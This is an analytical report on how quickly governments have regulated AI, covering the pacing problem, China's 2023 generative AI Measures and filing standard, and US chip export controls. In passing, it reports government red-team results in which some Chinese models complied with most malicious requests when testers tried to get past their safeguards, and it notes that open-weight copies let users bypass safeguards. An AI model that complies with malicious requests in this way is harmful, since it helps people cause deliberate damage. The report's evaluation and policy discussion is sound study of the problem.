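# How fast governments have regulated AI, and what that shows about controlling its misuse

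## The claim that regulation lags, and how to measure its speed

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, agency rules, export licences and orders to single companies, and these have moved at very different speeds. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, a broad statute that sorts AI systems by risk, in April 2021. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives amended dates under which the Act's duties for one large group of high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027. In June 2026, a US order took two of Anthropic's Claude models offline three days after their release.

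The Act's timetable fits a common belief that law trails technology by years, but the June order does not. How fast have governments acted on AI, and where they have acted quickly, does that show they could control people who deliberately use AI to cause harm?

### The pacing problem and the dilemma of control

Legal scholars use the terms "pacing problem" and "institutional lag" for the common claim that law and regulators change more slowly than the technology they govern. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a book on the subject. In it, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that the gap was growing because computing power, DNA sequencing and the resolution of brain scans had all improved exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower over recent decades.

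In one of Marchant's examples, the US Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically. Enforcing the old duties literally after a revision would be absurd. The drafting is as much to blame as the pace of science, since anyone who read the whole statute could have foreseen the clash. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) gives a clearer example of delay. Fifteen years earlier, Marchant had taken part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. The industry was still regulated throughout that time by general laws on chemicals and consumer products.

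The exponential curves are also weaker evidence of regulatory lag than they seem, because they measure what a technology can do, and a rule need not change every time that measure doubles. A ban on fraud covers fraud by letter, telephone and chatbot alike. A rule that names a technique or sets a numerical threshold becomes outdated much faster, so the pacing problem is most serious for rules of that kind.

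David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in 1980. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarizes it by saying that regulators cannot manage a technology's risks early on because they know too little, and cannot manage them later because they have too little control. By then, people and firms have adapted to the technology and have an interest in keeping it as it is. Collingridge's example was the car, whose design and use were easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. Decades later, Genus and Stirling reviewed this work in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and linked it to current concerns about responsibility and accountability in innovation.

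A faster legislature would shrink the pacing problem but do much less for Collingridge's dilemma, because it would act before a technology's effects are well understood. Its rules may therefore regulate the wrong thing.

### Why rules arrive late

Procedure is the most familiar cause of delay. A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and wait before the final version takes effect. Other laws require it to analyze the paperwork a rule would create and the effect on small businesses, and the White House budget office reviews significant drafts from most agencies. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that agency officials found those two long-standing analyses the most burdensome requirements. The agencies had little data on staff hours or cost, so nobody could say how much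 of the delay each step caused. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a post on an environmental law blog, adds that some of the delay may come from the technical difficulty of the questions.

A lack of information slows governments down before any procedure begins. Liu, who writes about robots that run on general AI models, calls this observational lag. Official statistics count industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, but they do not record which tasks the robots have taken over or whether they use a general model. A labour ministry that responded promptly to those statistics could still miss most of the change.

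Lobbying is the third usual explanation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry with a lot at stake will organise better than a public whose members each have little at stake, so regulation often serves the firms it covers. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, note that this "capture" can happen without corruption, through officials who move between government and industry or firms that know more than the regulator. But lobbying does not always slow a rule down. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that Meta supported US federal legislation on children's apps because one federal statute would cost it less than a patchwork of state laws and court cases.

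Scarce expertise makes regulatory capture easier, since a regulator without engineers must ask the industry how its products work. But institutions can build expertise when the law gives them a reason to. US federal judges must screen scientific evidence before a jury hears it, and Marchant and colleagues write in their book that this duty drove many judges to educate themselves about new technologies.

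Most proposals for helping regulation keep pace with technology sacrifice something for speed. Marchant's list includes expedited rulemaking, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and broad principles in place of detailed prescriptions. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) suggested letting the European Commission amend more of the AI Act by itself, but acknowledged that this would reduce democratic legitimacy because the Parliament and the member states would no longer actively approve each change. Voluntary codes are faster still. Marchant and a colleague collected 634 such "soft law" programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they did what they promised.

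### Obedient AI and the burden on governments

Much technical research on AI safety aims to make systems do what people intend. If it succeeded completely, it would produce obedient AI, meaning a system that reliably does what its user or owner asks, whether or not the request is good. Today's commercial chatbots are not obedient in this sense, because their developers train them to refuse some requests.

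Obedience prevents an AI system from causing harm by ignoring its operators, but it does not prevent misuse, which is harm that a person or organisation causes on purpose with a system that works as asked. A system that damages a power grid because it ignored its operators has malfunctioned, while one that does so because a criminal told it to has been misused. A system that follows instructions better is more useful to both nurses and fraudsters, and obedience alone does not enable it to distinguish between them.

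If an AI system obeys its user, someone else has to stop harmful instructions. Developers can do part of this by screening customers and blocking requests, and obedience helps them because an owner can order an obedient system to respect legal limits. But developers compete for customers, and they cannot supervise a copy that runs on somebody else's computer. Governments have to do the rest. A plan that relies on obedient AI for safety therefore has an unstated assumption that governments can act in time and effectively. It also assumes that the government is not giving the harmful orders itself.

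Speed alone would not make that premise true. The plan needs regulatory capacity, meaning a regulator's ability to change what firms and users do. Capacity takes legal power, staff, expertise, information and persistence as well as speed. A ministry that can issue an order overnight has little capacity if it has no one to check whether firms comply.

### Pessimists and optimists

The view that regulation lags behind AI has support among specialists. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps disagreements among experts instead of pushing them towards consensus. They invited 203 people in 2024, and 29 responded, including academics, EU policymakers, think-tank staff and a few people from industry. The first round asked how likely it was that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for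 governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. Of the 22 who answered, 18 thought this likely or very likely and the other four were neutral. About 86 per cent called the prospect undesirable.

The experts' comments complicate that picture. One observed that the AI Act had taken years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed and premature. Another called the idea of a necessary lag "an old argument and not universally true", arguing that regulation expresses values to which new technology must adapt. In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the EU's rules useful as AI changes. Enforcement resources ranked first, with 67 per cent of the panel rating them very important, twice the share for a technology-neutral definition of AI. The panel was small and European, and its answers were expectations from mid-2024, not measured delays, but they suggest that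 people who work on these rules worry about weak enforcement as well as late drafting.

The opposing view holds that governments react strongly once a danger becomes visible. In late 2023, its supporters pointed to a single year's events: President Biden's executive order on AI, a British summit on AI safety, congressional hearings, and a public warning from leading scientists about human extinction. All this happened before AI had done much harm or had much effect on the economy. They predicted that societies would regulate AI by default and tighten the rules as systems improved, because people plan ahead, consult experts, and have time to learn when capabilities grow in visible steps. They worried more about clumsy rules, such as the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, whose ban on breaking digital locks caught people who had infringed no copyright.

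Since 2016, some writers on catastrophic risk have used the term "sleepwalk bias" for forecasters' habit of predicting that people will fail to act on a disaster they can see coming. Extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will respond to it. Forecasts also often double as warnings, so forecasters may make them gloomier than they really expect. For example, many people expected computers to fail when the date changed to 2000, but a large repair effort took place before then. Climate change and the collapse of major fisheries are counterexamples, since early warnings did not prevent the damage. At most, sleepwalk bias is a reason to discount gloomy forecasts somewhat.

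The optimists' evidence also has a weakness, because it consists mostly of attention and first steps, which can be reversed. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Both camps could be right, because governments could issue many rules quickly and still leave gaps that a determined criminal could exploit.

Rinehart rejects the assumption that a lag is bad, borrowing the idea of a real option from finance, where a firm that can invest now or later benefits from keeping the choice open. Similarly, a regulator that makes a rule early gives up the chance to make a better-informed one later, so the benefits of acting early must outweigh that lost flexibility. Rinehart adds that US agencies are not idle in the meantime, since more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents are already relevant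 to AI. The argument is strongest where mistakes are easy to fix. If Collingridge was right that a technology becomes harder to control as it spreads, the option loses value as regulators wait, and if a harm is irreversible, the chance to prevent it may pass before the evidence arrives. Rinehart responds that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detection helps only if it leaves time to act.

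### A clock with seven stages

People who disagree about whether government is slow have often compared different pairs of dates. A fuller measure starts with a trigger, the event that put the problem before regulators, and records the date of each later stage. Time to rule runs from the trigger to a binding text, time to application from the trigger to the day the text's duties apply, and time to enforcement from the trigger to the first formal act under the text against a named firm or set of firms. The dates when firms or users changed their behaviour and when the harm itself changed matter more than any of these, but they are harder to find.

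A hypothetical case shows how far apart the dates can be. Suppose newspapers reveal that forgers are using chatbots to produce fake medical prescriptions, and the health ministry responds.

| Stage | What happens in the invented case | Time since trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Newspapers expose the forgeries | 0 |
| Draft | The ministry publishes a proposed rule | 4 weeks |
| Binding text | The minister signs the rule | 3 months |
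| Change in behaviour | The largest chatbot firms start to block such requests | 12 months |
| Application | The rule's duties take effect | 15 months |
| First enforcement | The ministry fines one firm | 34 months |
| Change in harm | Pharmacies still see as many forgeries as before | None by month 48 |

The minister can truthfully say that the rule took three months, while a critic can point out that almost three years passed without a fine. The big firms complied before the law required it, so the late fine makes the rule look weaker than it was. The forgeries continued because the forgers had moved to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer. If pharmacies had seen fewer forgeries, the ministry would still need to rule out other causes, such as a switch to electronic prescriptions.

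The choice of trigger can affect how fast a government appears to have acted as much as the choice of finish. If a pharmacists' association had warned the ministry two years before the newspapers did, the time to rule would be 27 months instead of three. Almost all governments look slow when the count starts at the first expert warning, and faster when it starts at a scandal.

Liu proposes a useful test, under which a government has responded only once it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, releases money for adjustment, or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end the lag. A formal review counts even though it binds nobody yet, so a government can pass the test long before it makes a rule. Liu also asks how much of the activity a measure covers, which dates alone cannot show, since a regulator can act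 within a week and still reach only a tenth of the relevant firms.

### How long ordinary rules take

Ordinary rulemaking provides a baseline for these stages. GAO studied 16 significant US rules from 2006 to 2008, chosen at random within a few health, safety, environmental and financial regulators, and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that the sample does not represent all agencies or all rules. Legal Planet reported a similar average, over four years, for US rules that began with an advance notice, an extra step in which the agency announces that it is considering a rule. Economically significant rules with both that notice and a small-business analysis took almost five years. Legal Planet pointed out that the notice may not cause the delay, because agencies may use it mainly for rules that are already complicated or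 contentious.

European legislation can take longer. The Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in January 2012. The Parliament and the member states adopted it in April 2016, and its duties applied from May 2018, six years and four months after the proposal. This figure leaves out the years in which the problem built up before the proposal. The US averages also leave out that earlier period, since they run from when an agency begins work on a rule to the final text.

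The main faster route within ordinary US law is the interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. An agency may use it when it finds "good cause", meaning that prior comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The law separately exempts rules on military or foreign affairs from prior comment. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers 128 major rules, mostly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Of these, 55 were responses to the COVID-19 pandemic. Outside the pandemic's peak years, agencies issued between two and ten a year, out of more than 2,000 final regulations of all sizes.

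Agencies invited comments afterwards on 99 per cent of the interim final rules in that group, so this route mostly postpones public scrutiny. They reported on economic effects for only 66 per cent of the 128 rules, and less often for the pandemic ones. GAO did not judge whether the agencies had been right to skip the earlier step. An AI rule that becomes binding within a year of its trigger would match the fastest of the 16 in the older sample, even though its time is counted from an earlier stage.

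## China's 2023 rules on generative AI

China's rules on generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, came faster than any of the 16 US rules that GAO timed. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and seven Chinese government bodies signed binding rules 222 days later. That count starts at ChatGPT's release, which triggered the rules, an earlier starting point than GAO used.

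China's 2023 rules on generative AI are the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, known in English as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, led the drafting. Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* compares the draft with the final version and gives the dates of the public consultation.

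| Step | Date | Days since ChatGPT's release | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 0 | |
| CAC publishes a draft | 11 April 2023 | 132 | 132 |
| Public consultation closes | 10 May 2023 | 161 | 29 |
| CAC approves the revised text | 23 May 2023 | 174 | 13 |
| Date of the joint order | 10 July 2023 | 222 | 48 |
| The Measures take effect | 15 August 2023 | 258 | 36 |

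More than half of the 258 days passed before the public saw a draft. CAC then approved a heavily revised text 13 days after comments closed, so officials probably began revising while comments were still arriving. Getting the other six bodies to agree probably took up part of the next 48 days.

Chinese regulators began restricting chatbots before the Measures existed. Angela Zhang's law article *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* reports that by February 2023 the authorities had barred Tencent and Ant Group, two of China's largest technology firms, from building ChatGPT into their platforms. Apple later removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese app store on official orders, and the press reported this two weeks before the Measures took effect. Regulators must have relied on older powers in both cases. The first visible results under the Measures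 were approvals. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had permission to offer their services to the public by 4 September 2023, day 278.

### Why the rules came quickly

Issuing the Measures as a ministerial rule saved a lot of time. Ministries can issue such rules on their own authority, without a vote in the National People's Congress, China's legislature, where a statute can take several years. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its 2023 legislative plan, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023), but that law is still unfinished.

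The ministries also had little new law to write. They based the Measures on four existing statutes on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Zhang argues that the Measures largely repeat duties firms already had. For example, providers must not infringe intellectual property when they train a model, but the Measures do not define what counts as infringement, a question that courts in many countries are still trying to settle.

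The Measures also refer providers to procedures from three earlier sets of rules. Since 2018, online services that could sway public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment. In December 2021, four agencies issued rules requiring firms to file details of their recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news feed or shop, with the regulator. A third set of rules required labels on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for deepfakes and other synthetic media. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* describes how the algorithm and deep synthesis rules created and then amended the registry that became a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance.

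Chinese regulators issued the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023. They also cover generated text, so providers of Chinese chatbots already had binding duties 41 days after ChatGPT's release.

The speed therefore looks less surprising if it is measured from an earlier trigger. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which published Sheehan's research, traces the deep synthesis rules to face-swapping videos that caught the Chinese public's attention. Concern about deepfakes moved through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020, while regulators adopted stopgap measures and asked technical bodies to study the options. Counting from those videos, the preparation took more than five years. The 222 days measure how quickly China could adapt an existing system to a new product.

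Zhang identifies fear of losing control over public discussion as the main reason for China's early AI rules. In 2018, regulators had the news app Toutiao temporarily removed from app stores over inappropriate content, which its owner, ByteDance, blamed on its algorithms. They then required ByteDance to add human oversight. CAC had practiced this kind of supervision for years before chatbots arrived.

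Chinese regulators also face fewer checks than Western ones, who are often slowed by long legislative procedures and judicial review. But that freedom can also harm the economy. Between 2020 and 2022, China penalized its technology firms at unprecedented speed, and the campaign wiped more than US$1 trillion off their market value. Zhang writes that the erratic policy deterred investment in consumer technology.

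### What changed between the draft and the final text

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated the April draft into English. A lawyer, Cai (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, set the draft and final versions side by side in Chinese. The main differences are these:

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
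| Scope | Developing and using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Services to the public only, with an explicit exemption for research and internal use |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
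| Prohibited output | Providers must filter it and stop it recurring within three months, for example by retraining | Providers must stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no deadline |
| Misconduct by users | Providers must suspend or end service for illegal or unethical conduct, including writing malware | Providers must act against illegal conduct, with warnings and restrictions as milder options, and report it |
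| Security assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch | Services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' real names | Required | Clause removed |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |
| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The change in scope may be smaller than it looks. In Huang and colleagues' translation, the draft applied to research and development in their own right. But the Chinese sentence can also mean that the draft covered developers only if they served the public, which is closer to the final rule. Sun and Zeng had noticed that the draft also did not make clear whether a service licensed to one company for internal use was "public".

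The explicit exemption still mattered to firms. The Chinese lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) wrote in *平衡与发展* that it greatly reduced the burden on developers before launch and eased the worries of companies that wanted to use generative AI for their own office work.

The effect of removing the real-name clause is also unclear. In *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, Jia and Wang (2023) concluded on the day the rules were published that people could now apparently use chatbots anonymously. But the draft had based the real-name requirement on the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force.

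Some duties became stricter in the final rules. Providers must report illegal content and illegal use to the authorities, whereas the draft only required them to act on it. Inspectors can demand that firms explain their training data and algorithms and provide technical support. CAC also gained an explicit power to have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. Sun and Zeng link this change to Chinese users who reached ChatGPT through accounts bought on the black market.

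### Whether speed came at the price of weaker rules

Zhang argues that the final text "significantly watered down" the draft and offers the Chinese public little protection. In her account, the Measures were meant mainly as a signal. Chinese agencies and courts have wide discretion and watch closely for the leadership's preferences, so a visibly softened rule encourages officials to enforce it gently and investors to return.

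The timing fits this account. China's economy was in a slump, youth unemployment passed 20 per cent in June 2023, and US limits on chip exports gave Beijing another reason to go easy on its AI firms. CAC had issued the draft alone, but the state planning commission and the science ministry, which are responsible for growth, also signed the final text. Zhang infers that officials who favoured AI development had prevailed over those who wanted strict control.

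Others see the changes as sensible corrections. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* points out that even the most advanced language models invent facts, so no provider could have met a duty to produce only true content. The three-month deadline would have been especially hard on open-source developers, who would have had to keep retraining old versions. Sun and Zeng describe a shift from duties about results to duties about conduct. They add that nobody could guarantee the accuracy and objectivity of data collected from the open internet. Companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime had given feedback on the draft, which seems to have influenced the revisions.

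Both interpretations have merit, but for different clauses. The public lost very little when a duty to make an effort replaced an impossible guarantee of accuracy. It is less clear which interpretation fits the removal of the three-month deadline, because a regulator that found it too short could have extended it. Removing the ban on profiling users favoured providers, because they could have obeyed it without technical difficulty. The loss of the fines mattered less, because the maximum was only about US$14,000 and the penalties in other statutes still applied.

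It is harder to show that softening the rules sped them up. Milder duties may have won over the other ministries, which might have taken much longer to sign a stricter text. But a government worried about investor confidence had a reason to want a rule that was both quick and mild, in which case neither quality caused the other.

Officials also saved time by postponing the difficult details. The Measures require providers to prevent prohibited content, but they don't include a test of how well a model must do this. A standards committee published a technical document on this in February 2024 and a draft national standard that May. The final standard, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), took effect on 1 November 2025. That was 1,067 days after ChatGPT's release, more than four times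 as long as the Measures took.

### How a service gets permission

The Chinese term for the approval process is *beian*, or filing. In practice it works more like a licence, and Zhang calls it one. Jia and Wang noticed that the final text no longer explicitly required the assessment to come before launch, but firms still waited for approval. The process now has five main steps.

1. The provider works out which route applies. A service that could sway public opinion needs a filing with CAC. An app that merely calls on a model that has already been filed, for instance through a programming interface, needs only a registration with the local internet office.
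2. The provider checks its training data. It samples each source before and after collection, and it must reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
3. The provider tests the model's answers against the national standard.
4. The provider applies through its local internet office, and CAC completes the filing.
5. After launch, the provider displays the model's name and filing number where users can see them. The standard also requires a new internal assessment after every important update.

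For the test in step 3, the provider must first compile a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk in every language and medium the service supports. It must refresh the bank at least once a month. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Another part of the test checks whether the model refuses the right questions. The provider compiles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and samples at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the sample from the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the sample from the second. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a provider cannot pass by making the model refuse every sensitive subject.

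The standard is formally a recommendation, although its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process. CSET doubts how far regulators can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new versions quickly. The 41 organisations that drafted the standard include Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, all of which build or sell AI models. These companies know how such systems work, but they also have an interest in a test they can pass.

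The filing system has grown quickly. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed a filing by 31 October 2026, and another 955 applications had registered locally. In September and October, 224 applications registered and 133 services completed filings. That is about 66 filings a month, twice the average since the Measures took effect.

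These numbers show that the procedure reaches far beyond the few largest companies and that regulators can process many applications. They are weaker evidence of how strict the procedure is, because CAC's notice does not say how many applicants it turned away or penalised, or how many services operate without a filing. Liu asks what share of the market any government response covers, and nobody can work that out for this system without those figures.

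### What the rules control

The 31 risks in the standard fall into five groups. Eight are violations of what the standard calls "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern harm to other people's rights, including their privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice.

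The list of 31 risks does not mention hacking, biological weapons or chemical weapons. Regulators could bring some requests for help with these under broad headings such as "endangering national security" or content that other laws prohibit. But a provider could fill its question bank without testing whether the model will help someone break into a hospital's computers. CSET's translators chose "safety" over "security" because the standard mainly addresses accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse.

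The final Measures cover misuse in general terms. A provider that discovers a user committing a crime with its service must act, keep records and tell the authorities. The draft gave writing malicious software as an example of misconduct, but the final text dropped all the examples. Writing malware to attack someone is still illegal, so the change may make little legal difference, but it removed the only explicit prompt for providers to watch for it.

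US government tests suggest that Chinese models restrict political content more tightly than they restrict help with crime. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published results for DeepSeek's models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure of them complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the US models tested.

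The same DeepSeek model, R1-0528, was the most heavily censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was censored to a similar degree in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. This pattern fits the rules, which cover services to the public in mainland China. Developers can evidently make a model avoid particular subjects when they have a strong reason to, and Chinese regulators have given them one mostly for political subjects.

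A newer model did better on some requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, which the Chinese company released in June 2026, refused most requests for help with clearly malicious hacking. But it refused no tasks that involved building working attacks on software when the request had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than US ones.

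These evaluations have limits. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and the commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to announce that "American AI dominates". CAISI also evaluated GLM-5.2 by running a downloaded copy on its own servers. A filed Chinese service has to monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal material, so it might block requests that a downloaded copy would answer.

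The filing system regulates companies that offer a service, but downloaded copies of a model matter most for misuse. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, and CAISI notes that people who run such models themselves can get around the safeguards. A criminal who runs the model on a private computer has no provider to monitor or report requests, and a criminal outside China is beyond CAC's reach anyway. The potential harm is also growing, as CAISI found that a later model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, outperformed GLM-5.2 at building software attacks.

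The clearest Chinese step against this danger came from a company, Moonshot, which announced in October 2026 that it had removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new open-weight model, while keeping the model's general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company did not want to release a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A week earlier, China had proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities. Moonshot may have had that proposal in mind, though there was also wider concern about AI-assisted hacking at the time. When Moonshot made its announcement, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, the proposal was still open for comment.

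Zhang expects the Chinese government to act decisively once an AI danger becomes obvious, because a failure would damage its legitimacy. But she worries that some dangers will become obvious only when it is too late to reverse them. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and China's fast procedures do not solve it. CAC could move quickly on chatbots partly because it already knew which harms it feared from them.

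### Whether the speed repeated

China's later rules on AI have also been quick by international standards, but slower than the Measures. The Measures applied 126 days after CAC published the draft, while its rules on labelling and on AI companions both took longer.

The deep synthesis rules of January 2023 required providers to label certain synthetic content, and the Measures repeated this requirement for generated images and video. Neither text specified exactly what a label should look like or where it should go. A standards committee issued voluntary guidelines in August 2023, and regulators published a draft rule and a draft mandatory standard in September 2024. The final standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025, according to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions. It covers visible labels and the hidden data that a file must carry.

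The labelling rules took effect almost a year after the draft, a gap nearly three times as long as for the Measures, and more than two and a half years after the first general duty to label. A ministry needs only a sentence to order firms to label their output, but platforms and developers need a shared technical format before one company's software can detect another's labels.

The companion rules apply to chatbots that imitate a human personality and form an emotional bond with their users. CAC published a draft in late December 2025, and the rules took effect on 15 July 2026, about 200 days later. Companion apps spread gradually, so the trigger for these rules is harder to identify than ChatGPT's release, and only the later stages of rulemaking can be compared.

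CAC's 2023 draft Measures would have required providers to prevent all users from relying too heavily on chatbots or becoming addicted to them, but the final version kept that duty only for minors. The December 2025 draft rules on companion apps would again require providers to step in when adults show signs of emotional dependence. The narrower duty may have been reasonable when few people used such apps, but it left adults out for almost three years.

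The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has added AI companions to its existing filing system, as it did with chatbots. Its notice for September and October 2026 lists one "human-like interactive" service among the 133 that completed filings.

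## US export controls on AI chips

Chinese regulators control generative AI when a company offers it to the public. The main US rules on AI since 2022 apply much earlier in the supply chain, to the chips that developers use to train and run large models. Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the best chips, and a few factories make them, chiefly those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The chip supply is therefore a chokepoint, because it depends on so few firms that a rule on them affects everyone who needs the chips.

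The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of sensitive US goods. It released its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and parts of that rule took effect the same day.

### How BIS can act without asking first

BIS can regulate quickly because of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets it require a licence for exports, for re-exports from one foreign country to another, and for transfers within a foreign country. Section 1762 exempts these rules from the usual requirements for a proposal, public comment and a delay before they take effect, and BIS does not need to show "good cause" for skipping these steps.

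In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on this exemption and adds that the general exemption for military and foreign affairs would have been enough by itself. The Act also has a separate procedure for emerging technologies that includes public comment, but BIS decided against using it because of what it called the urgent need to counter China's actions.

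US law would achieve little here if it stopped at the US border, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS deals with this through "foreign direct product" rules. A chip made abroad falls under US export law if it meets three conditions:

1. The maker used certain US technology or software, or made the chip in a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself a product of such technology.
2. The chip is powerful enough to exceed the thresholds in the rule.
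3. The seller knows that the chip, or a computer containing it, is going to China.

Nearly all advanced chip factories depend on US tools, so nearly all of them meet the first condition. A non-US company that designs a powerful chip and has it made in Taiwan can therefore need the US government's permission to sell it in Shanghai.

BIS can also act faster than it does through rules by notifying one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a named export. Under the 2022 rule, a senior official can give such notice orally for supercomputers and chip factories, as long as a written version follows within two working days.

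Nvidia received a letter of this kind on 26 August 2022. It required a licence to export the A100, then the standard chip for training AI, or its successor, the H100, to China or Russia. AMD, Nvidia's main US rival, said it had received a similar notice. BIS's press release of 7 October, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), mentions "company-specific restrictions" on AI chips in recent months but does not name the companies.

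A letter binds only the company that receives it, so another firm could still sell an equivalent chip. The October rule extended the restriction to all companies in stages.

| Date | Step | Days since Nvidia's letter |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2022 | Nvidia receives its letter | 0 |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS releases the rule, and limits on chipmaking equipment apply | 42 |
| 12 October 2022 | Limits apply to Americans who help advanced Chinese chip factories | 47 |
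| 21 October 2022 | Limits on advanced chips and supercomputers apply | 56 |
| 7 November 2022 | Deadline for completing, without a new licence, exports already on their way on 7 October | 73 |
| 12 December 2022 | Public comments close | 108 |
| 7 April 2023 | A temporary licence for assembly and testing work in China expires | 224 |

The controls on chips took effect two weeks after those on equipment, but Nvidia and AMD had already received their letters, so Chinese buyers had little chance to stock up on the best chips during the delay.

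The trigger for this rule is less clear than the trigger for China's, which was ChatGPT's release. BIS cited China's military modernisation, its surveillance of its own citizens and its stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. China published that aim in July 2017, more than five years before the rule. BIS can act within days or weeks once officials have decided to, but the US government may have taken years to decide.

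Firms complained that the 2022 rule was rushed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised it in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which summarises 43 public comments on 78 topics. One commenter thought only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 text, and another said BIS had seemed unprepared to advise the public on it. BIS rejected the first criticism but simplified the text. It said it had not given companies six months to prepare because Chinese buyers would have used the time to acquire chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

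### The thresholds of 2022, and the chip that slipped under one

BIS had to define "advanced chip" in terms an exporter could check against a data sheet. The 2022 rule set thresholds on two measures, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both.

The first measure is now called total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip would reach with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

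The second measure was interconnect speed, the total rate at which a chip can exchange data with chips other than its memory. The threshold was 600 gigabytes per second. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and each chip must keep sending its partial results to the others.

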